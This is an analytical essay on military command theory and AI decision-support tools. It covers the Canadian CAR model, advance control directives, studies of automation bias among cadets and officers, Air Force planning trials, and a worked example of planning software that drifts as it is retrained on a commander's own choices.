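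Pigeau and McCann saw the helicopters as a warning about newer technology. The "common operating picture", a shared display of the operation, was supposed to help subordinates use their initiative. But it also lets a general see what a captain sees, which makes micromanagement easier. Pigeau and McCann did not conclude that micromanagement is always wrong, since a general may know about an enemy battalion that the captain can't see.

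Their 1996 paper, as Day summarises it, distinguishes irrelevant control from excessive control. Control becomes irrelevant when its purpose disappears. For example, a battalion might waste effort on a weekly report about a minefield that engineers cleared months ago. Control is excessive when it leaves no room for people to deal with one another or make decisions, as when a patrol leader has to radio for permission at every fork in the track. According to Day, this can lead to abdication of responsibility, resignation and loss of initiative. Irrelevant control is probably easier to cure. A headquarters can abolish the minefield report in a day, but abolishing the radio rule won't immediately restore the patrol leader's habit of making decisions.

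The 1996 paper suggests several reasons why over-control develops. Soldiers would rather act than seem indecisive, and following a procedure counts as acting. Militaries also had plenty of time during the Cold War to elaborate their procedures. Automation, which helped make up for cuts in personnel, then made it tempting to follow rules instead of using judgement. Control is also easier to describe than command, and so easier to measure.

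The pressure to act and the ease of measuring control can together create a self-sustaining cycle. Suppose the company guarding the mountain road sends out patrols and logs each one, to show that it is doing something. Headquarters reports 40 patrols that month, takes the figure as proof that the company is doing its job, and asks for 50. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and each report looks better than the last. But the patrols may be going out when no convoys are on the road, and headquarters couldn't tell this from the log. Day notes that the cycle tends to obscure the original reason for acting and the commander's intent.

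The patrol cycle is a form of feedback, but where a thermostat compares the temperature with a target, the cycle compares this month's activity with last month's and ignores the colonel's goal of getting the convoys through.

### Half of the components

Their 1999 paper, again in Day's summary, considers how control affects competency, authority and responsibility. Longer-range weapons, sensors and simulators can increase a commander's competency if they are well designed. Control can also reduce competency. Day's example is a display that projects flight information onto the glass in front of a pilot. Pilots who are new to it may stare straight ahead and miss a threat from the side.

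Equipment can also increase commanders' competency at the expense of their authority. Communication systems are usually concentrated in rear areas, so commanders who depend on them may understand the battle better but lose personal authority with soldiers at the front, who seldom see them. Over-control tends to weaken intrinsic responsibility, because people who are never allowed to decide feel less obligation towards the result.

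The CAR model has four components of competency, two of authority, and two of responsibility. The 1999 paper claims that control can explicitly support only half of them: physical and intellectual competency, legal authority, and extrinsic responsibility. It can't explicitly support emotional or interpersonal competency, personal authority, or intrinsic responsibility. But control can still damage components that it can't support, as the examples of the rear areas and over-control show. Day reports that Pigeau and McCann therefore recommended that militaries assess every proposed change to control for its effects on all the components.

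The table applies this rule to software that writes and ranks plans for a battalion commander. The possible effects are conjectures that an assessor would have to investigate.

| Component | Supported by control, on the 1999 claim | Possible effect of planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical competency | Yes | More sleep before an operation |
| Intellectual competency | Yes | Faster comparison of plans, but less practice in devising them |
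| Emotional competency | No | Less stress, but less practice in coping with it |
| Interpersonal competency | No | Fewer discussions with the staff, so less practice in persuading people |
| Legal authority | Yes | None |
| Personal authority | No | A loss, if soldiers believe the program makes the decisions |
| Extrinsic responsibility | Yes | Less willingness to answer for a plan that the program wrote |
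| Intrinsic responsibility | No | Less commitment to a plan that doesn't feel like the commander's own |

An assessor who considered only the first two rows would probably approve the software.

The claim about half of the components was debatable even in 1999. Training programmes count as control in the Canadian model, and a leadership course can teach interpersonal skills, so control supports more than half of the components unless "explicitly" restricts the claim to equipment and rules. But control can't supply the willingness to be held accountable, which extrinsic responsibility requires in the 2002 article.

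Conversational software weakens the claim further. A lieutenant can rehearse a meeting with an angry militia leader, played by the program, until the insults no longer provoke a reply. A colonel can ask for help with a letter to a dead soldier's parents. If these methods work, control can support interpersonal and emotional competency.

Pigeau and McCann treat night-vision goggles as extending physical competency, although the wearer's eyes are no better when the goggles come off. By the same standard, a program that suggests tactful words extends the colonel's interpersonal competency while the colonel uses it, even if the colonel hasn't become any more tactful. Like the goggles, the program may be unavailable when the colonel needs it.

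The claim holds up better for personal authority and intrinsic responsibility. Personal authority comes from other people. The colonel's letter might earn some, but the parents and the battalion might take it back if they learned that a program wrote the letter. Intrinsic responsibility, by definition, comes from the officer. A program can remind an officer why a mission matters, but the officer still has to care. By this count, control can now support perhaps six of the eight components.

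### The 2002 warning about automation

In 2002 Pigeau and McCann used the CAR model to warn against "empowering" automated systems. They understood the attraction, since such systems could attack and defend very quickly. But they expected trouble for command, and their argument has these steps:

1. A military that empowers an automated system gives it authority.
2. The system can't accept responsibility for its actions.
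3. The system therefore has authority without responsibility, which is dangerous command.
4. The human commander will still be expected to accept responsibility for what the system does.
5. The human commander now has less authority.
6. The commander may therefore have responsibility without enough authority, which is ineffectual command.

The conclusion about the commander holds only for an officer who accepts responsibility. An officer who says "the system fired, not me" avoids the ineffectual quadrant, but the outcome is worse because nobody is willing to answer for the shot.

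Military commanders usually keep the authority they delegate, but the claim that the commander has less authority assumes that they lose whatever they give to the system. A colonel who lets a captain negotiate with the militia can still forbid a deal, replace the captain or take over the talks. Similarly, an officer who switches an air defence battery to automatic mode can switch it back. The officer may even have gained authority, because authority in the CAR model includes the resources at a commander's disposal, and the battery can now engage targets that no crew could handle.

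Sometimes the commander does lose authority, or the time to use it. If superiors order the officer to leave the battery in automatic mode, the superiors have taken some of the officer's authority. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and the officer needs a minute to understand what the radar shows, the officer still has the legal authority to stop the battery from firing, but not enough time to use it well.

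This officer lacks opportunity, which the Canadian model treats as a condition for will. The CAR model has no separate axis for opportunity, so an assessor who read only the regulations would find nothing wrong with the officer's position. The captain in Vietnam was in a similar position, although no machine had made any decisions in his case. He was still the company's commander, but with three superiors overhead he had little chance to command.

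### Authorising actions in advance

One way to restore the commander's opportunity is to move it to a time when there is no hurry. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an advance control directive for a machine that will act without them. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Commanders may likewise be unable to follow events, because the machine acts too fast, because it does so little that their attention wanders, or because they have too many machines to watch.

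Before the operation, the commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow the simulation for a fast system, such as one that counters cyberattacks, until a person could follow each decision, and speed it up for a slow system, such as a long-range underwater surveillance vehicle. The directive would then set out which missions the system may carry out, in what terrain and weather, and with what attitude to risk. It would also set out who is responsible for what.

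Under the Canadian definition, the people who write such a directive are commanding, because they set the conditions for starting and stopping control. This is a good reply to the claim that automation reduces the commander's authority, because an officer who has only 20 seconds to judge a missile could have spent weeks judging what the battery should do about missiles of that kind.

Devitt thinks commanders who sign off on a decision are responsible for it only if they also decided freely, knew the circumstances and were capable of acting on the decision. Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane and competent soldier who has lost these abilities because a complex system gave them too small a role. Such a soldier isn't responsible for what happens. In the 2002 warning, an officer loses authority but remains responsible. On Devitt's account, others might still blame that officer, but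 unfairly.

The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. Advance care directives have been of some use, for example with dementia patients, but there is much evidence that they have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and people rarely discuss them in enough depth to cover what happens. War is no easier to foresee, but Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions. This is true of a torpedo with fixed software, but not of a program that keeps learning after the commander has signed, unless the directive forbids learning or expires whenever the program changes.

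Directives could also change what makes a good commander. Devitt expects commanders of autonomous systems to need less courage in the face of danger and more patience for long hours of simulation. An officer chosen for those qualities might write excellent directives. But soldiers at the front might grant such an officer little personal authority, for the same reason they grant less to commanders who stay in rear areas.

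Devitt also argues that people need good information to decide freely. In medicine, a directive may be invalid if the patient would have chosen differently with better information. By analogy, commanders can't be morally responsible if somebody gives them partial information to serve an agenda. Commanders who succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, have abdicated their duty to reason for themselves. Devitt therefore pays more attention than the 2002 warning does to how software can influence a decision that a person still makes. But Devitt also expects AI to help with planning by modelling the outcomes of many options. A commander could then sign a directive based on options that a program had selected.

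### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a different arrangement. They are responding to the idea of "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. They define such control as requiring a human operator to oversee a system directly and be able to intervene. They object that constant supervision sacrifices the machine's speed and depends on a communication link that an enemy can disrupt. Instead, they would apply mission command to machines. The commander would state an intent and set limits, the machine would work out how to proceed, and humans would remain accountable.

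In their fictional example, a commander in the middle of a battle has to evacuate a badly wounded soldier in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast but exposed route, one partly hidden under trees, and one that is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The link returns partway along, the commander approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

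The example supports the view that a commander can delegate without losing authority. The commander chose the route, set the reporting limit and could have rejected the detour once the link returned. But the vehicle decided on the detour while it couldn't reach the commander. If the soldier had died on the way, the commander would have had to answer for a decision the vehicle had already begun to carry out, which is close to the situation in the 2002 warning. Hepworth and colleagues invented the story to illustrate their concept, so its good outcome isn't evidence that such vehicles would decide well.

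The analogy with a human subordinate is also incomplete. When a colonel puts a captain in charge of a road, the captain normally accepts responsibility along with the authority, so both are answerable for the road. Hepworth and colleagues say that the commander delegates responsibility for local execution to the vehicle, while humans keep the accountability. In the Canadian model, the vehicle can't accept that responsibility, so all of it stays with the commander. As commanders delegate more decisions, they have to answer for more decisions they didn't make. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that the vehicle can't trust the commander in return, and think the commander's confidence in the vehicle may be sufficient.

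The vehicle also drew up the three routes and supplied the figures for comparing them. After the mission, it reviews its performance to optimise its systems, so the next commander will choose from routes that a slightly different program proposes.

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that, because of a quirk in its programming, gives more weight to familiar data when it decides whom to follow. It stays so close to the platoon sergeant that soldiers think it has grown fond of the sergeant. If each day spent following the sergeant makes the sergeant's signal more familiar, the habit will strengthen itself. A planning program that learns from a commander's choices can similarly strengthen its own preference for familiar plans.

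### What commanders get to choose from

Software can change the plans available to a commander in response to the commander's own choices. The work of Pigeau and McCann described so far does not include this feedback loop. Over-control restricts what people may do, and the 2002 warning concerns who has authority.

Suppose a planning program offers a brigade commander equal numbers of plans that move the brigade by road and by river. The commander slightly prefers roads and chooses six road plans for every five river plans, so about 55 percent of the chosen plans use roads. If nobody retrains the program, half of the plans it offers will still use roads, and the commander will still choose road plans about 55 percent of the time.

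Now suppose the makers retrain the program after each round of choices, so that the next plans it offers match the mix the commander has just chosen. In the second round it offers six road plans for every five river plans. The commander's preference hasn't changed, but it now applies to a menu that already favours roads, so the odds of choosing a road plan are 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 to 1. The program then offers plans at those odds, and so on. After *n* rounds, the odds on offer are 1.2ⁿ to 1, and the proportion of type A is:

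1.2ⁿ / (1 + 1.2ⁿ)

| Rounds of retraining | Odds of type A on offer | Type A offered | Type A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 59% |
| 5 | 2.49 to 1 | 71% | 75% |
| 10 | 6.19 to 1 | 86% | 88% |

After ten rounds, the commander's preference for roads is as slight as it was at the start, but anyone reading the record would think it was strong. The commander has made every choice, has kept full legal authority and may accept full responsibility for the results. Nobody has restricted those choices, since the commander could ask for a river plan at any time. An assessor watching for dangerous or ineffectual command would see neither.

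Suppose a new commander with no preference takes over at this point. This commander will choose road plans 86 percent of the time, because that is how often the program offers them. If the makers keep retraining the program on these choices, road plans will remain 86 percent of those it offers. The predecessor's slight preference, greatly magnified, will therefore persist under the new commander.

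Human staff officers who notice that the colonel dislikes rivers may also stop proposing river crossings. But the colonel can ask them why, and they will probably know. The program's record shows that the commander chose roads, but not why.

The program learns from which plans the commander chose, not from which plans worked, so it can drift toward road plans even if they are no better. If they were better, the drift would be harmless and would even save time. Retraining the program on the results of operations would help, but evidence about river plans would become scarce, since the share of chosen plans that use the river falls from about 45 in 100 at the start to 12 in 100 after ten rounds. An enemy who noticed the shift could concentrate on the roads.

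How far the menu drifts depends on how the makers retrain the program. If they set each new menu's odds to the square root of the odds among the plans just chosen, they pull the menu back towards an even mix. The odds on offer settle at 1.2 to 1, because the commander's choices turn these into 1.44 to 1, and the square root of 1.44 is 1.2. Type A then stays at 55 percent of the plans offered and 59 percent of those chosen.

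The rule that militaries should assess every proposed change to control would catch the drift only if somebody treated each retraining as such a change. Even then, each step, such as a move from 50 to 55 percent, looks harmless, so testers would have to compare the program with the original version, for instance by keeping a frozen copy, as Richard and colleagues suggest. An advance control directive could also require a minimum share of river plans, but somebody would have to realise before signing it that the choice between road and river would matter.

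## Evidence on how machine advice changes human decisions

Whether planning software would steer a commander depends on how officers respond to its recommendations, which they may accept too readily. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that it erodes the user's ability to control the system. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a gunner might fire at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile, or miss an attack because the screen is blank.

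Officers may also accept too little machine advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Evidence that officers overrule machines is therefore reassuring only if the machines were wrong.

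### Recognising wrong advice

An officer needs intellectual competency to notice that a recommendation is wrong. Kahn and colleagues ran the newest test of this in May 2025 at West Point, the US Military Academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part. Each cadet judged from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

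After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep or change their first answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries.

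The main comparison covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |

The rates of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because these rates are shares of all trials and the AI was wrong in only about half. In a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. By either measure, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the public.

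The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their table has 516 trials, nearly as many as one would expect with an AI adviser in total. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and an AI adviser in four of the nine experimental conditions, that total would be about 524. If the AI was right in half of the 516, the 229 supposed rejections are nearly 90 percent of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who could identify three aircraft in four would usually have been right to begin with, so the count probably includes many who already agreed with the adviser. This makes the conclusion that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms weak.

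The result on wrong advice is more reliable. If anything, the same problem makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was, because people who start with more right answers have more chances to be talked out of one. But it is uncertain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They may have done so because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. A difference remained after the regression controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, and all of them attended one American institution. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably helped, but accept that they can't prove it.

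The adviser's description also influenced the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when it was supposedly still being tested. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater trust in the tested adviser as well calibrated, and tested systems normally do deserve more trust. But in the experiment, the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. An exaggerated claim from a manufacturer might therefore sway cadets in the same way.

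The task and the public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-reliance, and that the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

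On that evidence, the cadets' knowledge of AI could explain why they did better. But in Kahn and colleagues' 2026 regression, neither knowledge of AI nor experience with it predicted who would follow wrong advice. A regression that looks for a steady rise or fall can miss a curved relationship, so this result does not refute the earlier finding, but it leaves the cadets' advantage without a tested explanation.

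An Australian experiment found an even stronger case of people ignoring the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those from object-recognition software.

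The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Wrong labels did not detectably mislead them, and correct labels did not detectably help, even where the trainees needed help. In one set of clips, they decided correctly much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so they often shot someone who was no threat.

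Dobos and colleagues told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard the labels. The estimates are also imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could also see the camera footage for themselves. A commander can't tell whether a plan will work just by looking at it, and has to judge it by reasoning, which the program has often already supplied. People may rely more on a machine's advice in that situation than in aircraft recognition or the video clips, but neither experiment tested this.

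### How much authority officers would hand over

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the American services will draw their generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new AI technology that the army uses in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed.

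On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest, and fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. International regulation also increased trust. In terms of the Canadian model, these officers were willing to share some authority with a machine, and at least one wanted more precision where nobody would accept responsibility, asking for more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

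This counts against the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically. But Lushenko measured what officers say about trust, and an officer who is sceptical in a survey may still accept a machine's plan when tired. The descriptions also told the officers how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, which a commander can't know when deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

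### Advice about what matters most

In the aircraft and video experiments, the machine advised on a fact. Machines can also advise on which outcome to prefer, a question close to the purpose of a mission. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American cadets an assistant for a three-month course with exercises in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of assistant did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

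At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. The cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

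After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again. In the end, about two-thirds of the cadets gave their original answer, 19 gave an answer that was more protective of civilians, and one gave a less protective answer.

Nearly half of these future officers changed a judgement about whom to let die because an assistant advised it, and robot advisers had this effect about as often as human ones. But the change mostly disappeared when the officers heard the other side, and the advice did not commit them to a position. Very few wrote that they were simply following the assistant. Several denied that the robot had any right to advise them, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

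The design leaves both readings open. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the results don't show whether the second was more persuasive, was closer to what most cadets already believed, or just came last. No group chose three times without advice, so the study can't show how many people change their minds simply because they are asked again. With 41 and 21 cadets in the two groups, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference between robots and people.

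In the Canadian model, the cadets' reasons matter as much as their choices. Many cadets expressed intrinsic responsibility when they wrote that soldiers had signed up to bear the risks and civilians had not. These statements became more common after the second recommendation. Machine advice therefore seems able to prompt a sense of duty or weaken it, depending on what the machine recommends.

Working with a machine may still weaken the feeling of being responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), researchers had military cadets play drone operators. According to the study's preprint, the cadets decided whether to attack by weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The researchers varied the "moral behaviour" of the AI that assisted them, and the cadets reported less responsibility with both versions.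 But an indirect measure of whether they felt they were causing the outcome rose in the morally difficult situations.

The drop in reported responsibility partly fits the 2002 warning about automated systems. Pigeau and McCann expected commanders to lose authority over a machine but remain responsible for what it did. These cadets kept the authority to attack but felt less responsible for using it. This is a small step towards dangerous command, since feeling less responsible during an exercise is not the same as refusing to answer for a real attack. The indirect measure also shows that people's reports of their responsibility can differ from how they experience an action.

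### Plans by the thousand

Of these studies, only the US Air Force's 2025 trials, a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), dealt with courses of action. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first sprint, in which operators and software developers met in Las Vegas for two weeks in April 2025 to build prototype battle management tools.

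The second sprint took place that summer. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. It also reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone.

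The third sprint, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and routes. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, says machines produced them in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

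These numbers are the best evidence that accepting machine advice does not always do harm. An officer who picked one of the best system's plans without reading it would have had a valid plan 97 times in 100, while the staff's own plans were valid less than half the time. In that scenario, automation bias would have improved the result. Lushenko also cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. If that held here, an officer who kept overruling the best system would usually have replaced a good plan with a worse one.

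The comparison favours the machines because the 97 percent is for the best of several tools, whereas the 48 percent is for the people in general. The figures therefore do not show how the average tool compares with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the scenario was complex and not typically covered in Air Force training, which put the people at a further disadvantage. A trial on familiar problems might have narrowed the gap. The results also come from the organisation that ran the programme, which called them initial.

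"Valid" is also a limited standard, because a plan can respect fuel limits and tactics and still be the one the enemy expects. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers who use a system that is right 97 times in 100 have little reason to stay alert for the other three. The severity of those three errors matters more than the average accuracy, and the published percentages do not measure it.

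The trials are most relevant to the range of options, because planning software might narrow what a commander considers. The number of options clearly went up. The trials produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 for each, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the officer would see only the few ranked highest, so the ranking would determine the range. If only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, as in one case in the second sprint before a proposed fix, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid.

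More plans are not necessarily more varied. Three hundred plans that send the same aircraft along the same route at slightly different times are effectively one plan. To find out whether the software widened the commander's choice, researchers would have to group the plans by what distinguishes them, count the groups that the human teams had missed, and check whether officers ever chose from those groups. The Air Force's figures cover only what the machines produced, so they don't show how officers used it.

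Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, argues in its essay *The Autonomous Conductor?* that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander perceives. It quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who say that once a system has presented an option from a limited set, a person finds it hard to choose a different one. This is plausible, but the essay gives no measurements, and the case for this effect currently rests on argument.

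The experiments with cadets could not have detected narrowing, in which a commander never considers a plan that the program left out, because the researchers fixed the choices in advance. A cadet could call an aircraft friendly or hostile, a trainee could shoot or not, and the moral dilemma had five answers. Narrowing is an error of omission, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for such errors.

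### Skill after the machine has gone

A commander who used planning software for a year might gain experience of many more plans, or might become less able to devise one. Military researchers have so far mostly worried about this loss of skill without measuring it. Dobos and colleagues use the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling" for the fear that soldiers who leave ethical decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them through lack of practice. Their experiment lasted one session, so it could not show whether this happens.

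A 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues came closer to a direct test. It examined the work of endoscopists in Poland, doctors who use a camera to look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Their clinics had introduced software that points out suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without the software, before and after it was introduced. The doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards, although they were experienced and had used the software for only months.

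This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. But it measured the right thing, which is how well people perform without the machine after they have become used to it. A military could do the same by having staffs plan one in every few exercises without the software. Umpires would judge the plans without knowing which ones were made that way.

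The comparison with doctors is limited because commanders practise differently. An endoscopist does the same visual search many times a week, so a decline may show up quickly. A brigade commander rarely plans real operations and practises mostly in exercises. Software might therefore do less damage to a skill that was never in constant use, or it might take over the little practice that commanders get. It could also add practice if officers used it to generate opponents and unfamiliar situations. No experiment described here has tested officers' planning skill before and after they worked with such software.

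### In operations, 2025 and 2026

Armies have begun using machine advice before research has settled how it affects decisions. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses machine learning to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

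This speed may increase a commander's opportunity, because he or she can act on information before it is out of date, but it may also reduce that opportunity. In a hypothetical case, an officer has eight hours to approve 40 targets, or 12 minutes for each. If the software finds 400 targets in the same period and nobody adds more officers, the officer has 72 seconds for each. The officer still has the same legal authority over every target, but a tenth of the time to exercise it. Public accounts of the war with Iran describe how fast the information moved, but give little detail on how long officers spent on each target or how often they refused one.

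Project Ploughshares repeats reports that some targeting decisions in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds and amounted to confirming that the person identified was a man. Kahn and colleagues, citing later journalism about the Israeli system Lavender, think the initial reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

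The two accounts differ on who made the decision. If the first is right, officers did little more than pass a program's output to a weapon, and in Canadian terms they were controlling. If the second is right, senior commanders were commanding when they set the confidence threshold, and they are responsible for what followed. Both could be partly true, since a commander can set a threshold that leaves subordinates little to do except approve. Only records of who decided what, and how quickly, could settle the question.

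In Ukraine, both sides use software that combines reports from drones and other sensors into one picture. Ukraine has several such systems, including Delta, and some also make recommendations. Project Ploughshares discusses Russia's reported introduction of a system called Svod. Military analysts say one reason for it was that Russian officers had been unable to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Svod is meant to let lower levels of command respond faster, and one analyst considers it less centralised than comparable Western projects.

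If Svod works as intended, it would be an example of machine-run control that lets junior commanders do more. Like any shared picture of a battle, it could also lead to over-control. Project Ploughshares warns that Svod could encourage automation bias and blur responsibility. The essay cites no measurements of the benefits or dangers, and armies at war rarely publish any.

### Commanders over months

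The West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and the Air Force's first sprint lasted two weeks. Tossell and colleagues' cadets worked with an assistant for three months, by far the longest contact in any of the military studies. But the researchers measured the cadets' judgement only at the end, so there is no way to tell whether the three months changed it.

These experiments also have not tested commanders and staffs acting on machine advice. Kahn and colleagues say that non-commissioned officers, officers of other services and those in the middle or later part of their careers may be more prone to bias than cadets, or less. Lushenko's senior officers answered questions about trust but did not have to act on any advice. None of these researchers has followed real commanders and their staffs over months of using the same planning software to see whether they check it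 less, ask for fewer alternatives of their own, or get better at spotting its mistakes.

Such a study would need records that no short experiment can supply. Commanders would write down their own outline plans before seeing the program's, so researchers could tell whether the program added to their ideas or replaced them. The researchers would keep every menu of plans the program offered, including the plans nobody chose, and note when its makers updated it. They would occasionally plant a flawed plan, and occasionally switch the program off for an exercise. They would also interview commanders about decisions that went badly, before any inquiry had assigned blame, to learn whether they saw those decisions as their own.

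Researchers would also struggle to observe enough decisions. In the earlier example, a program's makers retrain it on the choices of a commander who picks road plans 55 percent of the time. A researcher would have to observe about 780 choices to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this slight preference from an even split at the usual 5 percent significance level, and no brigade commander makes that many in a few months. If retraining had already pushed the figure to 88 percent, about a dozen choices would be enough. Researchers who watched only the commander's choices would therefore not notice the drift until it was nearly complete. They could notice it much earlier by also counting the plans on offer, because a program that lists hundreds of options for each problem would show a measurable leaning after only a few problems.
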